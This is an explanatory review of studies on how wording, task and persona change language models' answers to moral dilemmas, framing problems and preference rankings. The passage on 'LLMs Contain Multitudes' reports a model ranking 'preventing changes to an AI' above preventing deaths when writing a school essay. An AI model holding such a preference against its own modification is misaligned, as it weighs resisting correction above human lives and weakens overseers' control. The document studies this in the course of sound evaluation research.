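| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The earliest and smallest models also gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, but only because they couldn't follow the question. GPT-1 answered "a lot" to one puzzle. Counting only the tempting answers would make GPT-1 look about as free of bias as ChatGPT-4.

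ChatGPT-4's success didn't depend much on writing out its reasoning. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer, it was still right 88% of the time. It also did well on 50 questions that contained a false assumption, like the one about Moses and the Ark.

These models are now old, and the study didn't test framing. The puzzles also have correct answers, so a model can avoid the mistake by getting better at arithmetic. A model that is excellent at arithmetic could still choose differently in the disease problem because of the word "die".

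### Value questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested how consistently models answer questions without correct answers. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" For comparison, 81 people each answered every paraphrase of a question, and 84 others answered several related questions about one topic. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as these people or more so.

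Moore and colleagues found that the average inconsistency across related questions was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3, on a scale where the maximum for two-way questions is about 0.46. But the comparison favours the models, because it uses the probabilities of a model's answers but only the single answer each person gave. A person who switches from support to opposition therefore counts as reversing completely. A model that goes from 55% support to 45% has also changed its most likely answer, but its measured change is less than 1% as large.

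A model that is unsure about everything scores well on this measure, which may partly explain the surprising result that models trained only to predict text were usually more consistent than their chat versions.

In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore says that the models were so inconsistent on controversial topics that we shouldn't ascribe values of this kind to them. But the human participants were also inconsistent about euthanasia and consistent about women's rights. If inconsistency about euthanasia shows that a model has no settled view, it should show the same about those people.

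### Small edits and changes of narrator

Models can resist one kind of rewording and be very sensitive to another. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then decided who was at fault, producing 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts. Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Changing the point of view, either by telling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.

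Most of the 7.5% could be noise. When a model judged the same unedited post three times, its verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases on average. Comparing these figures slightly understates the effect of the edits, because a verdict counts as changed only if one new answer differs from the majority of three earlier ones, which happens less often by chance than a disagreement among three answers. If only two verdicts are plausible for each post, noise should change about 3% to 6% of verdicts. The edits probably had a small effect of their own, particularly on GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts even though its three original answers disagreed only 3.9% of the time.

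Some of the small edits weren't trivial, either. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image.

The larger effect of point of view is also hard to interpret. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change who seems responsible or what they seem to have intended. In one example, "my ex" became "their partner". A third-person summary also removes some of the narrator's own voice, which may be evidence of their attitude. The study has no human baseline for the rewrites, so we don't know how many verdicts people would have changed.

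Models changed their verdicts most often in doubtful cases. A model changed its verdict only 8.9% of the time when it had originally blamed the other person, but 54% of the time when it had originally blamed nobody. So the average depends heavily on which posts the researchers chose.

The models were also sensitive to how the task was organised, so someone who tested only the small edits would have mistaken them for robust. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%.

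### Familiar tests and steady answers

Chandramouli and Gernand warn that the disease problem may be in models' training data. A model that chooses the same program under both wordings may therefore only have learned that switching is a mistake. Recognizing a framing test can also increase the framing effect. In Bose's experiment, the model showed a large effect only after the prompt said that this was a framing study.

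New scenarios reduce this problem, but a steady answer can still be misleading. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave four OpenAI models four versions of the runaway-trolley question. The small model GPT-4o-mini said "yes" to pulling the lever at least 88% of the time in each version. It also said "yes" when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were reversed, so its steady answer isn't good evidence of a firm opinion.

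Two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, showed more convincing robustness on this dilemma, answering "yes" at least 86% of the time in every version. They were much less steady on the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley means pushing someone off a bridge. o3-mini's "yes" rate there ranged from 2% to 71%, largely because it refused to answer 86% of the time when the prompt only named the dilemma, but never when the prompt described it.

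Himmelreich asked in one version whether the act was morally permissible and in the others whether the user should do it. These questions aren't equivalent, because a person can consistently think an act is permissible but not required. Even so, the same models were robust on one dilemma and not on a very similar one.

### When every answer is the same

Framing can also affect a model that always picks the same option. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model that returns a probability with each choice. In an edited framing problem, Jev chose the sure option all 1,000 times, whatever the wording or the order of the options. But it gave the risky option a probability about 11 points lower, on average, when the problem described losses. This shift was in the opposite direction to the usual effect on people, and it was never large enough to change Jev's choice.

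Models may also be robust to framing when decisions follow from clear rules. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories changed rule-based decisions by o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The stories did not change the outcome in any of the nine scenarios. This is what we want from a system that applies rules, and it is good evidence that these models will ignore an emotional story when a rule settles the case. It is weaker evidence about cases where the rule is unclear and the story might affect the decision.

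The answers from Bose's model had just as little room to shift when the prompt didn't mention a framing study. But when Bose added the instruction to be sceptical and independent-minded, the model's rate of choosing the sure option fell to near 50% under both wordings. This is better evidence of robustness because the wording could then have shifted the answers in either direction, although the instruction had already changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

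### Taking a yes-or-no answer apart

Suppose a model says "no" when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" again when asked whether it opposes the action. It may favour the word "no", the option listed last, or the negative verdict itself. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed an experiment to separate these causes from one another and from the model's stance. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations of model and reasoning setting, and collected 1.35 million answers, each in a new conversation. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

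Each dilemma contrasts an action that breaks a moral rule for the greater good with one that follows the rule. To measure a model's stance without a yes-or-no question, Huang asked it to rate how acceptable each course was. The questions varied the scale, the wording and the direction in which the numbers ran. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the stance is

θ = average rating of the greater-good course − average rating of the rule-following course.

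θ runs from −1, for a model that completely favours the rule, to +1, for one that completely favours the greater good. A model with θ near zero favours the two almost equally.

The yes-or-no questions varied two things, the verb ("approve" or "oppose") and whether "yes" or "no" came first. A model that treats the verbs as opposites will say "yes" to one question in each pair, so half of its answers will be "yes" whatever its stance. Huang's measure of the pull toward "yes" is equivalent to

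*c* = 2 × (share of "yes" answers) − 1.

This is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always says "no". If *c*₁ is the pull when "yes" comes first and *c*₂ is the pull when "no" comes first, then

word pull = (*c*₁ + *c*₂) / 2, and position pull = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / 2.

The formulas work because a preference for the word "no" has the same effect in both orders, while a preference for the last option favours "no" in one order and "yes" in the other.

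This still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict it expresses, so Huang replaced the words with letters. In some versions "A" meant yes and "B" meant no, and in others the reverse. The verb and the order of the options also varied, which gives eight combinations. Each letter expresses the affirmative verdict equally often and comes first equally often. If the model still gives the affirmative verdict more than half the time, neither its stance nor a preference for a letter or position can explain the excess. Huang calls this verdict attachment.

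"Approve" and "oppose" aren't perfect opposites, because someone who is neutral could honestly say "no" to both. Huang replies that the models rarely seemed neutral. When they could answer in their own words, they committed to one of the two courses of action in 97.5% of their responses.

### A visible bias and a hidden one

The table converts the pulls for two configurations into shares of affirmative answers. A consistent model would be at 50% in every column.

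| Configuration | "Yes" listed first | "No" listed first | Letters instead of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 5% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | 46% | 51% | 71% |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest visible bias in the study. When "yes" came first, its pull was −0.91, made up of a word pull of −0.70 and a position pull of −0.21. It answered "no" to almost everything, but this came from the word "no" and its position rather than from a bias toward rejection. When the answers were letters instead of words, its verdict attachment was only +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

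However, the letters introduced their own bias, with Sonnet 4.5 choosing "A" only about 30% of the time. Sonnet 4.5's figures are also less certain than most because only 43% of the planned sets of yes-or-no questions had a usable answer to every version.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models, looked almost perfectly consistent on the yes-or-no questions, with a pull of −0.08, which Huang could not distinguish from zero. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. It gave the affirmative verdict about half the time when that meant writing "yes", and 71% of the time when it could write a letter instead. An attachment to the affirmative verdict and a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out in the yes-or-no questions. The attachment appeared again when Huang replaced the letters with numbers or plus and minus signs.

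This hidden bias depends on how Huang reversed the question. In a further test, Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" meant taking the other course, which is closer to how Cheung and colleagues studied the yes-no bias. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13, which Huang could no longer distinguish from zero. But a word pull of −0.29, toward "no", appeared where there had been almost none. So Luna favors "yes" only in reply to certain questions with certain labels.

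All 23 configurations showed at least one pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Huang measured 276 pulls, so some such results would be expected by chance. After a correction for this, and with very small pulls excluded, 20 configurations still had at least one.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning greatly reduced some of these pulls. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5's pull on the yes-or-no questions shrank by 0.70, and the pulls of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 shrank by about 0.3. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the preference for the option listed last but left the word pull in place.

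In two OpenAI models, the pull on the yes-or-no questions is a poor measure of what reasoning did. GPT-5.4 mini's pull was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, so a little reasoning made it less consistent. Luna's pull hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, an improvement that the yes-or-no questions alone don't show.

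Turning on a reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of its answers. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 8,000 reasoning tokens but typically used seven tokens. A study that finds no difference between reasoning settings may have compared two settings in which the model answered immediately.

The Reddit study also found that four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall when the task changed. QwQ-32B often reconsidered its answer while reasoning but was the least stable of the four. The models tended to reconsider in the cases where they disagreed most, so hard cases may cause both the reconsidering and the instability.

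### Recovering the stance

Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, to find their stances. Another model then classified each response as favouring the greater good, following the rule or making no clear commitment. As a check, Huang repeated the classification with a model from a different family. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of responses and disagreed only about whether a response made a clear commitment.

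These decisions agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 over the 21 configurations that had written decisions. The yes-or-no answers agreed equally well with the written decisions once Huang had balanced out the pulls. A model can therefore give contradictory answers to approve-or-oppose questions and still order the dilemmas fairly stably, from those where it favours the rule to those where it favours the greater good.

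The ratings also show framing effects. Stances from equivalent rating questions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. This is much less than the largest effects on the yes-or-no questions, but enough to change which course a model favours when it is near a tie.

### Susceptible but decided

With a measure of stance, we can separate how strongly the wording pulls a model from how often it changes the answer. Huang uses the formula

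*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model favours the greater good under two equivalent versions of a question, such as one where "yes" expresses that choice and one where "no" does. The stance θ comes from the ratings. The two versions shift the model's effective stance in opposite directions, each by the susceptibility *m*. The function σ turns the result into a probability. The smaller *s* is, the more sharply the answer changes as the stance crosses zero, and a model with a large *s* often gives mixed answers.

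Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.3. If the model leans only slightly toward the greater good, with θ = 0.1, then

*p*₊ = σ(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 79% and *p*₋ = σ(−0.2 / 0.3) ≈ 34%.

The wording changes the probability by 45 points and reverses the usual answer. If the model strongly favours the greater good, with θ = 0.9, then

*p*₊ = σ(1.2 / 0.3) ≈ 98% and *p*₋ = σ(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 88%.

Now the gap is only 10 points, and the model usually gives the same answer under both wordings. It looks much more robust because it already strongly favors one answer to this question, but its susceptibility to framing hasn't changed.

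Under any standard that sets a maximum framing effect on a fixed list of questions, a model with extreme opinions about those questions will pass more easily than one with moderate opinions, even if both are equally susceptible to wording. A developer could improve a model's score by making its opinions more extreme, without making it any less susceptible.

Of three configurations with small pulls, GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off gives the best evidence of real robustness. It was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so the wording had many chances to change its answers, yet its estimated susceptibility to the answer words was only −0.03.

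Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split between the options on only three dilemmas. According to the formula, its pulls were small because strong opinions masked two opposing tendencies, one toward the word "no" and one toward the option listed first. These tendencies would probably be more visible on dilemmas where it was less certain.

Opus 5 with maximum reasoning is harder to classify because it was extremely decisive (*s* = 0.03). If its *m* were 0.1, the wording would reverse its usual answer only on dilemmas with a stance between −0.1 and +0.1. A set of 18 dilemmas may contain very few of these, so a small average effect is weak evidence about *m*.

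The formula assumes that the wording shifts every dilemma by the same amount, which may not be true. Huang tested the formula by using it to predict Haiku 4.5's pulls on ten new dilemmas before analysing any of its yes-or-no answers to them. The predicted average pulls were −0.44 for word and −0.37 for position, and the actual averages were −0.49 and −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position pull better. The formula helps explain why a small effect can be misleading, but this test gives little reason to trust it on a particular dilemma.

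### How much a missing effect proves

Failing to find an effect is strong evidence of robustness only if the study would probably have detected a real one. For GPT-5.4 mini, the 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from −0.12 to +0.09. This rules out a susceptibility as large as 0.3, but not a small one that could still matter near a tie. Unlike Chandramouli and Gernand, who used a ten-point margin, Huang didn't decide in advance how small an effect had to be to count as negligible.

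Robustness to one change also doesn't imply robustness to others. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, even GPT-5.4 mini had a verdict attachment of +0.22, which means it gave the affirmative verdict 61% of the time. Huang also kept the text of each story fixed, so the experiment didn't test the changes of narrator that had a large effect in the Reddit study.

The experiment also can't show whether models are more robust than people. Huang reports how often people chose each course in earlier research, but only as background, and nobody tested human participants on the full set of reversed verbs, swapped orders and neutral letters. So we don't know how large people's word pull would be, or whether some of them have a verdict attachment that ordinary yes-or-no questions don't reveal.

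## Whether one underlying belief or preference can predict answers across framings

A framing effect shows that the wording influenced an answer, but a more lasting belief or preference may have influenced it too. To look for one, researchers can infer a single number, called a latent variable, from some of a model's answers and check whether it predicts the others. This can work even if the answers change with the wording. A new wording can raise everybody's support for a policy without changing who supports it most and least, and Huang recovered models' stances on moral dilemmas from answers that contradicted one another.

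*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports this kind of test on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Sixteen answers about one patient

The questions came from three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease from the patient's age, medical history and other details. In the second, it judged from part of a game of Werewolf whether a particular player was a werewolf. In this game, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

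Each domain had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 outputs per case. Three of these were probability judgements: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between ranges. The other 13 were decisions between two options, such as whether to screen the patient.

Twelve of the decisions tested framing. Smolin and Wilder wrote them in matched sets of three, such as:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
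- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

All three framings call for the same action. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected loss is 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening has the lower expected loss when *p* is above one third. The bet's expected gain, 2*p* − (1 − *p*), is also positive when *p* is above one third. The other sets used loss ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

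This equivalence holds only for someone who cares about the average result. A person who dislikes gambling could reasonably screen the patient and decline the bet. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such framing effects are irrational.

### Inferring a belief and predicting with it

The latent variable is *z*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the model believes that the patient is ill or the player is a werewolf. For each decision *j*, the chance of a "yes" depends on *z* through

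logit P(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) and *β*ⱼ is positive.

Here *α* reflects how readily the model says "yes" to that question, and *β* reflects how much its answer depends on *z*. The model's working threshold for the question is the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. To give *z* a meaningful scale, Smolin and Wilder assume that the probabilities a model states equal *z* on average.

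The formula's simplicity matters because a single number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers, so a sufficiently flexible formula would fit any behaviour. In this formula, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves, and two latent numbers instead of one, but neither improved the predictions.

The researchers estimated the formulas from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. Suppose a model puts a new patient's risk at 40% and its other two judgements agree. If the model follows its instructions, it should accept the two-to-one bet on that patient.

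The main measure of the predictions was concordance, which is how often they correctly order two cases in which the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' outputs. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together.

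### When the threshold moves

GPT-5.6 Terra used thresholds close to the ones in its instructions under each framing, and framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Weaker models used different thresholds for framings that should have been equivalent, and often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to take the same action when it was described another way.

A model can fail an invariance test and still follow *z*. For example, its threshold might be 0.2 when the question gives costs and 0.5 when it offers a bet, while *β* is 2 for both.

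| Belief that the patient is ill (*z*) | Screens, given the costs | Accepts the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 69% |

For the patient in the middle row, the framing changes the rate of "yes" by 59 points and reverses the model's usual answer. But the model ranks the three patients in the same order under both framings, and anyone who knows *z* and the two thresholds can predict all six figures.

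To predict the weaker models this well, a researcher must first see how they respond to each framing. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter test, using one formula for all three framings:

logit P(yes) = *α* + *β* × (logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)),

where *τ* is the threshold that the instructions imply. They estimated *α* and *β* from two framings and predicted answers to the third. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, even when the domain was new as well. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities, so a belief that counts as 33% in one framing may not count as 33% in another.

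### How much does successful prediction prove?

A simple kidney-risk calculator would do well on the medical questions if someone programmed it to compare its risk score with the right threshold. Its score would serve as *z*, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. A model that also does well on Werewolf and social science is harder to dismiss, since no such calculator covers all three. Still, Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and deny that the models have beliefs. Interpretationists have more reason to be persuaded, because they think that having beliefs means behaving in ways that beliefs explain well.

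The study covers only single decisions about facts with two possible states, so it doesn't show whether one number would predict a model's answers about euthanasia or its attitude to risk. The main prompts also told the models to reason before answering, whereas Huang found some of the largest response-format effects in models with reasoning turned off. In the kidney prompts, the first option always meant "yes", so the study doesn't test what happens when the labels or positions change.

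The results may also overstate how well weaker models do, because Smolin and Wilder had to drop any case in which a model gave an unusable answer to even one of the 16 prompts. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

Nobody gave the same questions to people, so we can't tell whether a score of 0.9 is better than most people would get. Human thresholds would probably differ between framings too, since Tversky and Kahneman found that people who state probabilities and people who state odds can disagree by a factor of three.

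### One ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a similar quantity behind models' preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose option A would count as indifferent.

They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ*, which measures how much the model prefers it, and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

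P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has one of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Utilities can describe a model's choices well only if the model rarely prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that made each choice at random would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate below 1% in the largest models, and they conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

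This is good evidence against random answering. But a model could have one consistent ranking when it writes a news article and a different, equally consistent ranking when it writes a school essay. Neither would contain cycles, and a study that used only one kind of prompt would find only one of them.

### The same choices in five writing tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with more than 1.2 million choices by five models. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

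In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. Changing the writing task produced a statistically significant shift in 37% of the comparisons between tasks. The rate was the same for Llama 3.3 70B alone. For that model, paraphrasing produced a significant shift in 10% of comparisons (three of 30), and changing the temperature produced one in 5%, which is about what chance would produce. The paraphrasing figure is imprecise because it comes from so few comparisons, and none of these percentages measures the size of a shift.

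The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The broad order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from different tasks. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the trade-offs between outcomes changed considerably. Trhlik and colleagues measured each trade-off by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest.

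The 2.47 figure exaggerates the typical change because it compares the two most extreme tasks out of five, and noise alone would make their ratios differ. The average difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. A difference of that size could still matter a great deal if the ratio were between money and human lives.

Rankings within the human life category were among the least stable. A model that valued lives in every region equally would also produce unstable rankings here, because the outcomes would be nearly tied. But Trhlik and colleagues found significant shifts in 24% of comparisons in this category, so noise doesn't explain all of the reordering.

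When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in each of six world regions, out of seven. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other conditions. An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would have missed this. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the plain prompt produced some of the more unusual rankings, so researchers can't assume that it shows what a model prefers when nothing is influencing it.

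Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most sensitive to the task in the country experiment, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive. This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are more consistent. Capable models may be better both at recognising equivalent decisions and at adapting to different tasks, which could explain both results. Writing a news article and writing a Reddit post are different tasks, so adapting to them is not a failure of framing invariance in the strict sense. But five models are too few to establish this pattern.

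### The model, the conversation or the persona

Whether these shifts are evidence against a disposition depends on what is supposed to have it. That could be the model (the trained network that all its users share), a single conversation with the model, or the persona the model presents.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest treating each conversation as a separate agent. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for poetry one day and starts a game of chess with it the next. The agent in the chess game has no interest in poetry, but a desire to win explains its moves well. On this view, the chatbot's beliefs and desires change between conversations but still explain its behavior within each one.

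Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. Each quasi-agent belongs to a thread, which is held together by the memory of one conversation.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the model itself. A model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on several servers and one server may handle many conversations. A thread can continue even if the company's software switches models partway through.

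Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch produces a new mind, because the new model receives the transcript but not the internal states of the old one. They cite research in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it" and internally represented "rabbit" before it began the line. A different model taking over after the first few words might choose "habit" instead.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anything lasts through a conversation. Jonathan Birch argues that the continuing character is an illusion, and Keeling and Street (2026) defend the opposite view.

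A model's stated beliefs can change within one conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's on political questions after it read texts from the opposing side. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument can be reasonable, so these shifts aren't framing effects, but they mean that a belief measured at the start of a conversation may not predict answers at the end.

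Personas might explain some of these changes. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which models played 275 characters while researchers recorded the models' internal activity. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between the characters. The main dimension ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as a librarian, to roles such as a ghost or demon.

In their own small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to present itself as conscious, and shifted the stored internal activity from its earlier replies along this main dimension. They then asked the edited and unedited versions ten times each who they were. The unedited version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited version always called itself a "language model". The edited version's answers to 12 other questions also moved back toward those of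 an ordinary assistant.

A persona could therefore be a latent variable that researchers can measure inside the model as well as infer from its answers. However, this experiment used one long conversation designed to change the persona, so it doesn't show that replacing "saved" with "die" in the disease problem also changes it.

### Does dividing the model save its beliefs?

Most framing experiments compare answers from separate conversations. Treating each conversation as a separate agent would remove the contradiction from any pattern of answers. If a model gave opposite answers to the two versions of the disease problem, they would count as the answers of two agents who disagree. A model that answered 100 questions by tossing a coin, each in a separate conversation, would count as 100 agents with one belief each, and knowing all 100 beliefs would not help us predict the next answer.

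Beckmann and Butlin report a condition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that rules out treating each framing as a separate agent. Under this condition, we should attribute beliefs and desires to whatever a fairly simple set of them predicts well, without dividing the system too finely. The chess player meets the condition because its first ten moves are evidence of a goal that helps to predict the next thirty. A conversation that consists of one moral dilemma doesn't meet it, because if a preference reverses when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", the reversed answer is our only evidence that the new label created an agent with different values.

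Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model holds a belief specific to each conversation. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning. They then copied the conversation at the end of each piece and asked for a probability in each copy. About half the variance in the probabilities stated for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the answers that followed the same reasoning would have a standard deviation of about seven.

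In a further test, the model answered all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning about the same case usually had some predictive value too. This suggests that part of the belief comes from the model and part from the conversation. An evaluator can use only the model's part to predict a conversation that hasn't started.

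Trhlik and colleagues' results support dividing a model by writing task rather than by conversation. For each task, 50 average utilities and 50 variances summarise the model's choices between 1,225 pairs of outcomes, so the ranking is more than a restatement of those choices. But the same task can occur in thousands of conversations, so the results don't justify treating each conversation as a separate agent. We could describe five agents with one ranking each, or one model whose preferences depend on the task. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so dividing the model doesn't improve prediction.

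### One person in several roles

People also behave differently in different roles. A defence lawyer may argue in court that the evidence against a client is weak and admit at home that it is strong. One opinion, together with what the job requires, explains both statements, so we don't conclude that the lawyer has no opinion or is a different person in each role.

A model writing a Reddit post may be adapting to its audience. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't tell whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its view of what the user expects. They also didn't give the tasks to people. If a journalist ranked countries differently for a newspaper and for a video blog, we would probably attribute the difference to the audience.

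The comparison is weaker for memory. The lawyer can remember the trial at dinner and explain the difference, but a new conversation with a model usually starts with no record of the last one. Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure separates office workers' memories of work from those of the rest of their lives. Viewers can reasonably disagree about whether each worker is one person or two and still predict that someone who speaks English at home will speak it at the office, just as we can expect two conversations with the same model to share most of its knowledge.

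Beckmann and Butlin also discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People usually regard him as the same man after the accident, and he kept his earlier memories. A model whose persona changes during a conversation also keeps access to what came before, which Beckmann and Butlin count against treating the new persona as a new mind. But Gage's mild manner before the accident would have been a poor guide to his temper after it. Similarly, even if a model is the same agent in every writing task, an evaluator can't assume that a trade-off measured in one task will hold in another.
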